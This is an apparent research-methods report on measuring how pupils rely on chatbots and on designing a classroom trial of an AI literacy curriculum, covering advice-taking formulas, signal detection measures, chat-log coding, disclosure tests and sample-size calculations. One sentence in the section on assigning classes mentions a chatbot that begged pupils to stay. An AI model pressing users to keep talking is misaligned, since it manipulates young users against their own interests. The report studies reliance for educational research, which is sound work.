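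Acceptance rates do not show whether the chatbot influenced anybody. A pupil who already believes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon will accept a chatbot's claim that it is. This counts as over-reliance, although the chatbot did not change the pupil's belief. In 20 of the 22 studies, people therefore answered on their own first, then saw the AI's advice and could revise their answer.

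If the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose a pupil guesses that the Nile is 4,000 km long, a chatbot says 6,600 km, and the pupil settles on 5,300 km. The weight of advice is the pupil's shift towards the advice (1,300 km) divided by the gap between the first guess and the advice (2,600 km), or 0.5. A pupil who ignores the advice scores 0 and one who adopts it scores 1. The formula gives no result if the first guess equals the advice, and it can give extreme values if the two are very close. It also doesn't measure whether the advice was right, so researchers have to calculate it separately for good and bad advice.

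For questions with one right answer, Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of rates in 2023, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces. In plain words, they are:

switching to right advice = times the pupil changed to the right answer ÷ times the pupil was wrong at first and the advice was right

holding firm against wrong advice = times the pupil kept the right answer ÷ times the pupil was right at first and the advice was wrong

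These rates exclude the pupil who already believed the story about the Great Wall, but they also exclude many other answers. If a pupil gets 70% of 20 questions right at first and then sees advice that is right half the time, the switching rate will depend on about three questions and the rate for holding firm on about seven.

The two rates are also misleading if read separately, because a pupil who never changes an answer scores 0% on switching and 100% on holding firm. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets containing over 41,000 judgements by adults, including dermatologists diagnosing skin lesions and people trying to spot deepfakes. The adults held firm against wrong advice 80% of the time but switched to right advice only 34% of the time, so much of their firmness was a general reluctance to change their minds.

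The rates can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants who saw explanations with examples switched to right advice more often than those who saw explanations without examples. But they resisted wrong advice less often than participants who saw no explanation. The examples may simply have made people more willing to follow the AI.

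### Separating discernment from suspicion

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues that the usual definition of appropriate reliance can lead to contradictions. It proposes separating how likely people are to follow an AI from how well they can tell situations apart. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, offers a simple way to make a similar separation:

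*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) is about −1. The first measure, *d′* ("d-prime"), captures discernment. It is 0 if a pupil accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and it rises as the pupil gets better at telling them apart. The other measure, *c*, captures general suspicion. It is negative if the pupil tends to accept answers and positive if the pupil tends to reject them. (*d′* has nothing to do with the effect size *d*.)

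Suppose a pupil judges ten right and ten wrong answers before a lesson, and a similar set after it. The table shows the result and what a more successful lesson might have achieved.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *d′* | *c* | Sound decisions if the chatbot is right 50% of the time | Sound decisions if it is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 1.03 | −0.77 | 65% | 85% |
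| After the lesson | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 1.05 | 0.00 | 70% | 70% |
| After a better lesson | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 1.81 | −0.38 | 80% | 88% |

The pupil became more suspicious of the chatbot's answers (*c* rose from −0.77 to 0) but little better at telling right answers from wrong ones (*d′* hardly changed). This pupil would make worse decisions with a chatbot that is usually right. A school would probably still count the change as a success, because the pupil accepted half as many wrong answers and the gap between right and wrong answers accepted grew from three to four.

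A *c* of 0 may sound ideal because it is neutral, but the best value depends on the chatbot. If it is right a proportion *p* of the time and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a pupil makes the most sound decisions when

*c* = ln[(1 − *p*) ÷ *p*] ÷ *d′*

With *p* at 0.5, this gives 0, which was the pupil's value after the lesson. With *p* at 0.9 and the pupil's *d′* of 1.05, it gives about −2.1, which means accepting nearly every answer. A test in which half the answers are wrong therefore rewards a level of suspicion that would be harmful in ordinary use.

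Scores that combine the two kinds of mistake can mislead in the opposite direction. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, adding explanations to an AI's advice raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one display and 3.8 with another. But the explanations' effect on how people responded did not differ between right and wrong advice. Because three-quarters of the advice was right, people could raise the score just by following more of it.

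The formulas fail if a pupil accepts all or none of the answers of one kind, because *z*(1) and *z*(0) are infinite. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the number shown. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which tested whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones, used this correction only for participants with rates of 0 or 1. Applying it to everyone is more consistent. In the example, *d′* would then go from 0.87 to 0.95 and *c* from −0.66 to 0, so the conclusion would be the same.

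Twenty answers are too few to grade an individual. The pupil's true *d′* after the lesson could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 2.2. Averages over many pupils are much more precise, so researchers can use *d′* to compare groups.

What pupils do with the answers also matters. Graham and colleagues could not tell whether players of the game Bad News found posts less believable afterwards or were only using the rating scale more strictly. Measuring whether pupils choose to put an answer in an essay avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how they use a scale.

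### Tests with a live chatbot

With prepared answers, every pupil faces the same errors, but nobody can ask a follow-up question. A live chatbot is more realistic, but it may do the whole task by itself. Peh and colleagues, who are developing a test of AI use for employers, call the success rate of someone who just sends in the AI's output the task's "AI floor". Suppose a share *s* of pupils can do the human part of a task and the rest copy the chatbot, which succeeds with probability *f*. The share of pupils who succeed is

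*P* = *f* + (1 − *f*)*s*

A task on which copying sometimes works provides only 1 − *f*/*P* as much information about pupils' skill as one on which copying never works, where *f* is the proportion of the time that copying works and *P* is the proportion of pupils who succeed. If half the pupils have the skill and copying works 70% of the time, *P* is 0.85 and the task provides about 18% as much information. It would take nearly six such tasks to provide as much information as one that the chatbot always fails.

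Peh and colleagues recommend running the chatbot alone on every task before using that task, and again whenever the model changes. In about 700 simulated runs, they found that a current model could overcome many of the familiar ways of making a task hard. Schools may find it easier to plant errors in the chatbot's replies and record whether pupils catch them. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) suggests planting such errors.

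Pupils also need an option besides immediately accepting or rejecting an answer, which the Estonian trial did not give them. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which participants could decline to answer. In one experiment, when nothing was at stake, participants with access to AI advice said "I don't know" about 16 percentage points less often than those without it. They were also much more confident, but gave correct answers about 18 points less often. A test that forced everyone to answer would not have shown the drop in "I don't know" responses.

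A test could let pupils check the chatbot's answers. Researchers would score the decision each pupil makes after checking, and report separately how many checks each pupil made and whether those checks covered the answers that mattered. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking follow-up questions and clicks on sources. A click doesn't show that a pupil read the source, so the test could also ask which sentence in it supports the answer.

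### Why pupils also need a test without the chatbot

A pupil who copies all of a chatbot's right answers and rejects all its wrong ones would score perfectly on all these measures of reliance, but might still be unable to solve a similar problem alone. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, showed how much performance with and without a chatbot can differ.

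In autumn 2023, researchers ran a trial with nearly 1,000 pupils in about 50 classes at a large high school in Turkey. Some classes practised mathematics with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, and some with a tutoring version. The researchers had given the tutor the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructed it to offer hints without revealing the answer. The remaining classes had only their books and notes. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, then pupils practised and took an exam on similar problems without help. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

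| | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28% | 32% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Tutoring chatbot | 65% | 32% |

*The scores for the chatbot groups are estimates that account for differences such as earlier grades.*

The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by about half but lowered exam scores by about a sixth, an effect size of roughly 0.2. The tutoring version more than doubled practice scores and made no detectable difference to exam scores. A school that looked only at work done with the chatbot would have concluded that both versions helped. Asking pupils would not have corrected this mistake, because those who used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those who used the tutoring version thought they had done better in the exam than they had.

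It is less clear why the ordinary chatbot did harm. It gave the right answer only 51% of the time, so pupils may have learned its mistakes. Bastani and colleagues think it more likely that pupils relied on it instead of learning to solve the problems themselves. Dolan reports in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (2026) that the vast majority simply asked it for the answer. The 2024 version of the paper supports this explanation, because the chatbot's errors on a practice problem had no clear effect on how its users did on the matching exam problem. But the estimated loss on problems that the chatbot always solved was only 3.5 percentage points and could be due to chance, so errors may still have caused part of the harm.

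The distinction matters because chatbots now make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics. If those mistakes caused the harm, most of it should have disappeared. But if pupils failed to learn because they did not do the work, a more accurate chatbot could make things worse by giving them less reason to think. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a working paper from June 2026, also points to students skipping the mental work, according to FutureEd's *From the Field*.

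The Turkish trial tested a product rather than a lesson, in one subject at one school, but its method would suit the curriculum. Pupils could work on a set of problems with a chatbot, then solve matching problems alone, preferably a week later. The markers should be independent of the school, as they were in Turkey, so that teachers' expectations cannot affect the scores.

### Conversations and essays from real use

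Chat logs may show how pupils ordinarily use chatbots, rather than what they can do when tested. *Do Students Rely on AI?* analyses 315 conversations in which university students asked ChatGPT about a quiz question. For each one, it records, yes or no, whether ChatGPT was right, whether its reply addressed the student's question, whether the student followed the reply, and whether the student's final answer was right. Unlike the rates proposed by Schemmer and colleagues, this method does not need students to give an answer before they consult the chatbot, so it suits those who ask because they don't know where to start.

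Students followed 131 of 212 replies that were right and relevant (62%) and 30 of 56 that were wrong (54%). They could barely tell the two apart, with a *d′* of only about 0.2. However, inaccurate coding could make them look less discerning than they were. GPT-4o did most of the coding. Its labels matched human ones more than 85% of the time, but the researchers appear to have checked this on fewer than 30 conversations. If students really followed 80% of right replies and 40% of wrong ones, and coding errors reversed the "followed" label in a random 15% of conversations, the measured rates would be 71% and 43%, and the gap would shrink from 40 points to 28.

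"Following" a reply is also hard to define. One student asked for the formula relating heat to entropy and got it, but then divided by 20 instead of 293, probably because they forgot to convert the temperature to kelvins. The paper classifies this as following the advice but failing to apply it, yet its explanation of the example says the student did not follow the advice. Coders need a rule for such cases before they start, and two people should code a large sample independently.

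The quiz lasted half an hour in a setting the university had arranged. To study use at home, researchers could ask pupils to download and donate their chat histories, which would cover weeks of use, including late-night conversations that a classroom test can't reproduce. The data would be incomplete, because pupils can delete conversations, use several accounts or decline to take part. It also wouldn't show what happened after the chat, such as whether a pupil looked up the answer in a book.

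Ibrahim and colleagues point out that reliance on a chatbot can build up over many messages, and that a user may accept one part of a reply and reject another. Coders would therefore do better to track individual claims than to give a whole conversation one label. For example, if a chatbot gives a pupil four causes of the French Revolution and one is wrong, coders would record which of the four she uses.

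If the pupil hands in an essay, software can measure how much it resembles the chatbot's text. One simple measure is the Jaccard similarity:

Jaccard similarity = different words that appear in both texts ÷ different words that appear in either

In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) report an experiment in which 47 adults wrote about a short story by O. Henry, with or without an AI suggestion. They measured how similar the texts were to the suggestion in words, structure, meaning and sentiment, including the texts of people who had never seen it. This comparison is essential because two texts about the same story will be alike anyway. Similarity of meaning, with a maximum of 1, averaged 0.64 for people who had not seen the suggestion and 0.68 for those who had. Overlap in words rose from 0.093 to 0.108, with a clear rise when the AI had written a full answer but not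 when it had provided only bullet points.

Similarity between an essay and the chatbot's text doesn't prove over-reliance, since a pupil may be right to adopt a good point. Researchers can test for over-reliance by planting a false fact in the chatbot's text and checking whether it appears in the essay. They also need to know which AI text the pupil saw. Welzel and Vincent excluded seven of their 54 recruits for using outside tools against the instructions, and pupils working at home would have more opportunity to do so.

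### Questionnaires about dependence

Questionnaires are much cheaper than logs, but they are a poor substitute for observing behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' ratings of their own reliance on an AI system with how often they followed its recommendations. The correlation was 0.43, so self-ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. At that correlation, about 64% of people in the top half for self-rated reliance would also be in the top half for actual reliance, compared with 50% by chance.

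AI literacy lessons in a trial, like sex education, may also teach pupils which answers sound responsible. Questions about trust are no more reliable. Raees and Papangelis note that people can report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

Researchers have to use questionnaires to measure emotional reliance, because there is no right answer for a pupil to accept or reject. Many dependence scales ask about frequency of use or strong feelings, so a pupil who uses a chatbot every day for French homework could score high. It would be more informative to ask about recent events, such as how many nights in the past week a pupil stayed up later than planned to talk to a chatbot, or whether the pupil turned down a chance to see friends. The phone's screen-time record could confirm some answers, but it would not show whether a two-hour conversation replaced time with a friend or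 filled an evening when nobody was free.

### Measuring what pupils disclose

Researchers could measure disclosure under equal conditions by having every pupil talk to the same scripted chatbot, which asks for some details the task needs and some it doesn't. Pupils would play a fictional person so that they don't have to reveal anything about themselves.

Suppose each pupil receives a card about Leo, who is 14 and has missed three orchestra rehearsals to look after his sister while their mother is ill. The pupil asks the chatbot for help with a message to the conductor. The chatbot asks eight questions in a fixed order, and the card contains the answers to all of them. Four help it write the message: how many rehearsals Leo missed, when he can return, how well he knows the conductor and whether he wants to apologise. The other four ask for his surname, his street, his sister's name and his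 mother's diagnosis.

The formulas for discernment also apply here, with *H* as the share of useful questions that the pupil answers and *F* as the share of needless questions they answer. A pupil who answers the useful questions and skips the others has learned to judge what a task needs, while one who refuses everything has learned suspicion and will get a poor message. Four questions of each kind are too few, so each pupil would need several such tasks. A group of adults and older pupils should agree beforehand on which details are needless, and drop any that they dispute.

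The weakness of this test is that nobody is harmed if a pupil gives away Leo's address. Pupils may type it because it is on the card, or withhold it because they have guessed the purpose of the exercise. The test can show whether they know how to choose what to reveal, but not whether they do so with their own secrets when they are upset.

To measure disclosure, researchers need real conversations, but they do not need to read them. A program on the pupil's own phone or laptop could replace each name, school, address or medical detail in the chat history with a label. Only the labels or totals would leave the device. The program should count identifying details, such as a friend's surname, separately from sensitive ones, such as a mention of self-harm, because the curriculum aims to reduce only needless identifying details.

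Researchers should also report how many messages pupils send. If a pupil includes 12 identifying details in 40 messages before a lesson and six in 20 afterwards, the total has halved only because she uses the chatbot less. Her rate is still 30 per 100 messages, so she is no more careful about what she shares. The program that counts these details will miss some, such as nicknames, and this could bias a trial if the lesson leads pupils to use nicknames instead of names. Researchers should first test the program on invented conversations that include such disguises.

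Some things leave no trace in a log, and pupils may not admit to them in a questionnaire. A list experiment lets them answer without revealing themselves. Half the pupils, chosen at random, see four harmless statements, such as "I have asked a chatbot for a recipe". The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I have told a chatbot something I have never told a person". Pupils report only how many of the statements are true of them. Then

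share for whom the sensitive statement is true = average count for the long list − average count for the short list

If the averages are 2.1 and 1.8, the estimate is the difference, 30%. Nobody can tell whether a particular pupil is in that 30% unless the pupil says all five statements are true, so at least one of the harmless statements should be true of few pupils.

This privacy makes the estimates less precise. Suppose 400 pupils take part, half of them are taught, and each half is split evenly between the two lists. If individual counts have a standard deviation of 1, the estimated difference between taught and untaught pupils will have a margin of error of about plus or minus 39 percentage points. A list experiment could help show whether pupils conceal things in an ordinary questionnaire, but it would be a poor main outcome measure for a trial of a few hundred pupils.

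Studies of disclosure need to cover people as well as chatbots. Pupils could recall their most serious problem from the past month and answer separate questions about whether they told a chatbot and whether they told a person. Their answers would sort them into those who told both, only a chatbot, only a person, or nobody. The last group is the most important to track, because a lesson that led more pupils to tell nobody would have done harm even if pupils told chatbots less.

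### Consent, safeguarding and being watched

Researchers would normally need permission from both parents and pupils to collect chat histories. A pupil may have told a chatbot things she wants to hide from her parents, so the consent form should say that parents will not see the conversations. Pupils should be able to remove any conversation, or withdraw from the study, without giving a reason. Those who confide most are probably the most likely to refuse, so researchers should report how many refused. The friends and relatives whom pupils write about have not consented, which is another reason to remove names before the data leave the device.

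Privacy can also conflict with safety. If researchers read that a pupil is planning to hurt herself, they have to act, and in many places the law requires them to report suspected abuse. So they cannot promise complete secrecy, and pupils need to know this before they agree. Researchers who receive only totals will never see such a message, and a donated log may arrive weeks too late. The program on the device could at least show the pupil a helpline as soon as it finds signs of danger. Researchers should explain that this is not a monitoring service.

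The session with the scripted chatbot needs stricter rules, because a pupil might stop using Leo's story and type something true about themselves. If that happens, the chatbot should drop its script, stop asking questions and alert a trained adult in the room. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a study of AI-supported mentoring for disadvantaged students, used a chatbot with safety and escalation rules. A study that invites pupils to talk to a chatbot about personal matters needs at least that level of protection. Researchers must also tell pupils afterwards that the intrusive questions were deliberate. Otherwise, some may conclude that it is safe to give their address to a chatbot their school has approved.

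Pupils who know somebody will examine their chats may write more carefully, or move the embarrassing ones to another account. Taught pupils may hide more than untaught ones, because they know what the researchers hope to find, and that would distort the comparison. If the effect were equal in both groups, it would lower their figures but change the comparison little. Asking for past conversations helps, because pupils wrote them before they knew anyone would want them. The researchers could ask for the logs some weeks after the lessons, and pupils would remain free to refuse. This would work only once with each pupil, since anyone who had donated a log would expect another request.

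## How to run a trial of the curriculum

The largest official evaluations of AI in schools test chatbots and other products. A trial of the proposed curriculum would instead test lessons in how to judge those products, although it could borrow parts of the evaluations' design.

### Official evaluations under way

The Education Endowment Foundation, England's main funder of school trials, plans three trials on AI for spring and summer 2027. According to its *EEF launches three landmark studies*, up to 51 schools will test a guided version of Google's Gemini for mathematics homework, and up to 63 will compare guided and ordinary chatbots for science revision. In up to 20 more schools, pupils will learn biology with or without AI, and researchers will explore how well the pupils judge when to hand a task to AI. AI literacy lessons try to improve this judgement, but the biology trial does not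 test ways of teaching it.

Estonia's national programme, AI Leap, gives upper secondary students a version of ChatGPT that asks them questions before it helps. OpenAI's *The Future Starts in This Room* describes a 12-month randomised trial of the programme with roughly 20,000 students. Apolitical's 2026 case study, *AI Leap*, says findings were expected by the end of that year. The researchers are using chat logs as well as tests, so they may learn a good deal about how students rely on the chatbot. But OpenAI and the University of Tartu, which are evaluating the app with Stanford University, also helped to build it. AI Leap is already expanding across general and vocational education, according to Eurydice, a European education information network, but its chief operations officer said it was waiting for an impact study before approaching primary schools (Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee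 hears how Estonian schools use AI app*).

U.S. federal research grants are restarting, but in fewer topics. Those that Education Week names include STEM, literacy and transitions to work, but not AI literacy. The $256 million that the U.S. Department of Education awarded in December 2025 "to improve literacy" is for literacy in the ordinary sense.

In November, the Stanford SCALE Initiative's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counted 52 studies of AI in education that could show cause and effect, up from 20 in March. The initiative's March review found that such studies had hardly examined pupils' emotional and social development (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026). POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, reports that some AI literacy programmes improve understanding and critical evaluation, but that the evidence is limited.

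### Four groups

If a school taught all eight sessions and its pupils then checked more answers, the cause could be the practice, the facts they learned or the extra attention. Researchers could separate these explanations with four groups of classes. The usual-teaching group would get whatever teaching about AI the school already provides. The facts group would learn how chatbots produce text, why they make things up and where they tend to fail. The practice group would judge chatbot answers, get immediate feedback and check the answers against other sources. The full-course group would spend about half its time on practice and the rest on flattery, company motives, disclosure and telling somebody about a problem.

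| Comparison | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Facts and usual teaching | Whether knowing more about chatbots changes what pupils do with them |
| Practice and facts | Whether practice does more than the same hours of explanation |
| Full course and practice | Whether lessons on motives and disclosure change what pupils tell chatbots, and whether having less practice makes them worse at judging answers |
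| Full course and usual teaching | Whether a school should replace what it does now |

All three courses should last six hours and have equally good materials and teacher training. The facts group then also shows the effect of extra attention. PROMISE, a British trial of lessons to prevent depression, included a similar group that had ordinary personal and social education with two extra adults in the room (Parker, Nunns and colleagues, 2025, *Patterns of intra-cluster correlation coefficients in school-based cluster randomised controlled trials*).

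Two experiments summarised in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) suggest that the form of the teaching matters. Among 572 students at the University of Nottingham, brief written advice on learning with ChatGPT did not improve scores on a later test taken without ChatGPT. Among 95 undergraduates studying construction, those who used AI with a structured framework for writing prompts scored 0.86 standard deviations higher than those who had only lecture slides, while those who used AI without the framework gained almost nothing. The 0.86 figure is probably an overestimate because the sample was so small, and both experiments measured learning rather than reliance.

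### Assigning whole classes

Researchers have to assign whole classes or schools to each group, because classmates in different groups would soon share the card with the three checking steps. Of the 64 British trials of health programmes reviewed in *Characteristics and practices of school-based cluster randomised controlled trials* (Parker, Nunns and colleagues, 2021), 56 assigned schools and only six assigned classes.

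Pupils also talk to friends in other classes, so parts of the curriculum may reach the other groups. A forthcoming trial of a guide to Microsoft's Copilot for college teachers tries to prevent this by paying each college £100 if the teachers who get the guide do not share it, and by giving the other teachers the guide afterwards (Education Endowment Foundation's *Does guided use of Microsoft Copilot reduce the time teachers spend*). Money is unlikely to stop 13-year-olds from telling their friends about a chatbot that begged them to stay. Researchers could at least measure how much has spread by asking pupils in the other groups whether they recognise the steps on the card.

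Families should consent, and pupils should take a first test, before anyone knows which group each class is in. Otherwise, parents who like the sound of a course may be more willing to sign up for it. Only 21 of the 64 British trials clearly recruited participants before assigning them.

### How many classes the trial needs

The calculation begins as if researchers could assign pupils individually:

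pupils per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5% if the lessons make no difference. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance, called its power, of detecting an effect of size *d* if it exists. For *d* = 0.2, the formula gives 392 pupils per group.

Because classmates resemble one another, researchers then multiply this number by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (pupils per class − 1) × within-class correlation

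The within-class correlation is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes rather than within them. With 25 pupils per class and a correlation of 0.10, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.10 = 3.4. Each group then needs about 1,333 pupils, or 54 classes, and the whole trial needs 216 classes.

| Within-class correlation | Design effect | Pupils per group | Classes per group |
|---|---|---|---|
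| 0.04 | 1.96 | 768 | 31 |
| 0.10 | 3.4 | 1,333 | 54 |
| 0.20 | 5.8 | 2,274 | 91 |

In 2025, Parker and colleagues analysed five British trials. Most correlations were below 0.04 when pupils answered questionnaires about their feelings and behaviour, but they reached 0.2 when teachers rated a class. Nobody knows the correlation for judging chatbot answers. 0.10 is a cautious guess, and a pilot should check it, because researchers in earlier trials often assumed values far from those they later found.

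Assigning whole schools would require many more pupils. If each school has four classes in the year group, and the correlation is 0.10 between classmates and 0.05 between pupils in different classes, the trial would need 29 schools per group, or 11,600 pupils in total, compared with 5,400 if researchers assign classes. Leakage between classes shrinks the effect, which raises the number of pupils needed, but assigning classes still takes fewer pupils unless the other groups pick up about a third of the benefit. Assigning classes is therefore the better choice here, provided that no teacher teaches two versions of the course. Schools may also be keener to join if some of their pupils are sure to get a course. *Evaluation of Whizz Education* (Aston, Sahasranaman and colleagues, 2026) used a related design, in which each group of schools gave a mathematics program to some year groups and not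 to others.

If five pupils in every class of 25 miss the final test, the trial needs 57 classes per group instead of 54. The increase is small because classmates' results partly duplicate one another. Losing whole classes has a larger effect, and the number rises to 64 per group if a tenth of them also drop out. Half of the 64 British trials lost at least one school, class or year group.

### Main outcomes and advance registration

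The four comparisons, each with two outcomes, would give eight chances of a false alarm. If the lessons did nothing and the tests were independent, at least one result would look significant about 34% of the time. Researchers should therefore name two main tests beforehand. The first would compare the practice and facts groups on discernment. The second would compare the full-course and practice groups on how many needless details they give a scripted chatbot. Halving the permitted false-alarm rate for each test to 2.5% raises the number of classes needed per group from 64 to 77, for a total of 308 classes and 7,700 pupils.

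That is nearly six times the size of the median trial in Parker and colleagues' 2021 review. Adjusting for pupils' scores on the first test would reduce the number of classes needed by about 36% if those scores correlate at 0.6 with later scores, but by only 9% if they correlate at 0.3, which is plausible for a short test. A funder with less money should drop groups rather than make all four too small. Comparing only practice and facts would help schools decide whether to change the lessons that many already teach, but it would leave disclosure untested.

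Before the first lesson, researchers should publicly register the main tests, the proportion of right answers in them, the rules for excluding pupils and the planned analysis. Chen's team did this before its trial in China, but Xiong did not. One trial in the AEA RCT Registry, an American database of trials, tests an AI tool for Czech and Slovak pupils. It has curiosity as its primary outcome and test scores and mental health as secondary outcomes.

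### When to test, and what to do about absent pupils

Pupils would take tests one week, three months and a year after their course. The one-week test shows whether they learned anything. The three-month test should provide the main result, because by then pupils have had time to fall back into old habits. The one-year test shows whether a school would have to repeat the course. All three courses need booster sessions of equal length between the tests.

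Because taking a test can reinforce what students learned, a random half of the classes in each group should skip the one-week test. If only the classes that took it still do well later, the test helped preserve the effect. Researchers would request chat logs only once, at three months.

Some pupils will miss lessons. Researchers should still count them in the group their class was assigned to, an approach called intention-to-treat analysis. If a course lowers acceptance of wrong answers by ten percentage points among the 80% of pupils who attend and has no effect on the rest, the measured drop will be eight points, which is what a school can expect when it offers the course. Comparing only pupils who attended would make the course look more effective than it is if keen pupils attend more.

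The same approach can make a useful product look weak. Apolitical reports that 7,700 Estonian students had activated the AI Leap app by March 2026, about two months after its release, and just under half of them used it weekly. If the app raised scores by 0.2 among weekly users and did nothing for others, the average effect across all 20,000 students would be about 0.04.

Pupils who miss a test have no result to count. In a Sierra Leone trial of 48 mathematics classes, 1,763 pupils enrolled but the analysis covered 1,423. Researchers should return for a second testing day and report how many pupils are missing from each group. They should also recalculate the result assuming that missing pupils gained nothing from the course.

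### Fixed answers and live chatbots

Researchers should give every group the same prepared chatbot replies, so that an update to ChatGPT cannot change the test halfway through the year. They need four sets, one for the test before the course and three for the tests after it, and should rotate the order at random so that an easier set is not mistaken for progress. Prepared replies can still depend on what a pupil does. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), some British pupils who chose a wrong answer received a pre-written hint about the misconception behind it.

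But a pupil may learn to spot the mistakes chatbots make in 2026 and still miss new kinds in 2027. Each follow-up therefore also needs a live test, in which all groups use the same current chatbot in the same week. In the French workshop study, technical failures forced some pupils to switch between chatbots, including GPT-4o and the much older GPT-3.5 (*Teaching Students to Question the Machine*). The researchers checked that this had not undermined their comparison of good and weak prompts, but anyone running a trial should arrange reliable access to avoid the problem. They should also record each model's name, version and release or update date, as the reporting checklist in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) requires.

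Safety features make disclosure harder to measure. The app in *Regulating the AI Tutor* (2026), a study of German pupils aged 14 and 15, had safeguards against personally identifying information. If an app blocks a friend's surname, researchers cannot tell whether pupils have learned to leave it out unless the app counts attempts to enter it.

Even a live test in school covers only the chatbot that researchers choose. In an English trial with 464 teachers, use of an AI lesson planner called Aila fell over ten weeks, and the comparison group could use other AI tools (Education Endowment Foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter*). Pupils may switch chatbots too, so the request for logs should cover every service they use.

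### Checking for harm

The most serious risk is that pupils stop confiding in chatbots and tell nobody instead. Suppose 30% of pupils have had a serious problem in the past month, and a quarter of those told nobody. If about 1,400 pupils are tested per group, roughly 400 in each group would have had such a problem. If the share of these pupils who told nobody were five points higher in the full-course group than under usual teaching, researchers would normally put the difference down to chance. They should require less evidence when the result suggests harm, and treat a gap of this size as a reason to suspend the course. This rule would suspend a harmless course about one time in 15, which is an acceptable rate of false alarms.

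Researchers should also track symptoms of depression and anxiety, and how many pupils start using a companion chatbot after hearing about one in class. They should report results separately for pupils who already confided in chatbots and those who did not.

People outside the research team should review these figures after each test and be able to stop the lessons. In Estonia, the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics analysed the risks of AI Leap while the programme was still developing. The centre is separate from the foundation that runs the programme, but the university helped build the app, so a school trial would do better with reviewers from elsewhere.

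### Deciding in advance what the results will mean

| Verdict at three months | Practice compared with facts | Full course compared with practice |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Discernment is clearly higher, and pupils make no fewer sound decisions with a chatbot that is right 90% of the time | Pupils give clearly fewer needless details but answer as many useful questions |
| Failure | The plausible range rules out a gain of 0.2 | The plausible range rules out an improvement of 0.2 |
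| Unresolved | The range includes both 0 and 0.2 | The range includes both 0 and 0.2 |
| Harm | Pupils make clearly fewer sound decisions than under usual teaching | The share of pupils with a serious problem who tell nobody is at least five points higher than under usual teaching |

*A verdict of harm overrides the others.*

In a trial of this size, the plausible range would extend about 0.14 on either side of the estimate. An estimated gain of 0.03 would count as failure, since the true gain would be unlikely to exceed 0.17. An estimate of 0.10 would be inconclusive, because the true gain could be anywhere from slightly below zero to 0.24. Two good courses may well differ by only 0.1, and detecting a difference that small would take four times as many classes.

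If the practice lessons do no better than the factual lessons but both beat usual teaching, schools should choose whichever is cheaper to run. If pupils improve on the prepared answers but not with the live chatbot, the course has only taught them to pass the test, and schools should not adopt it.
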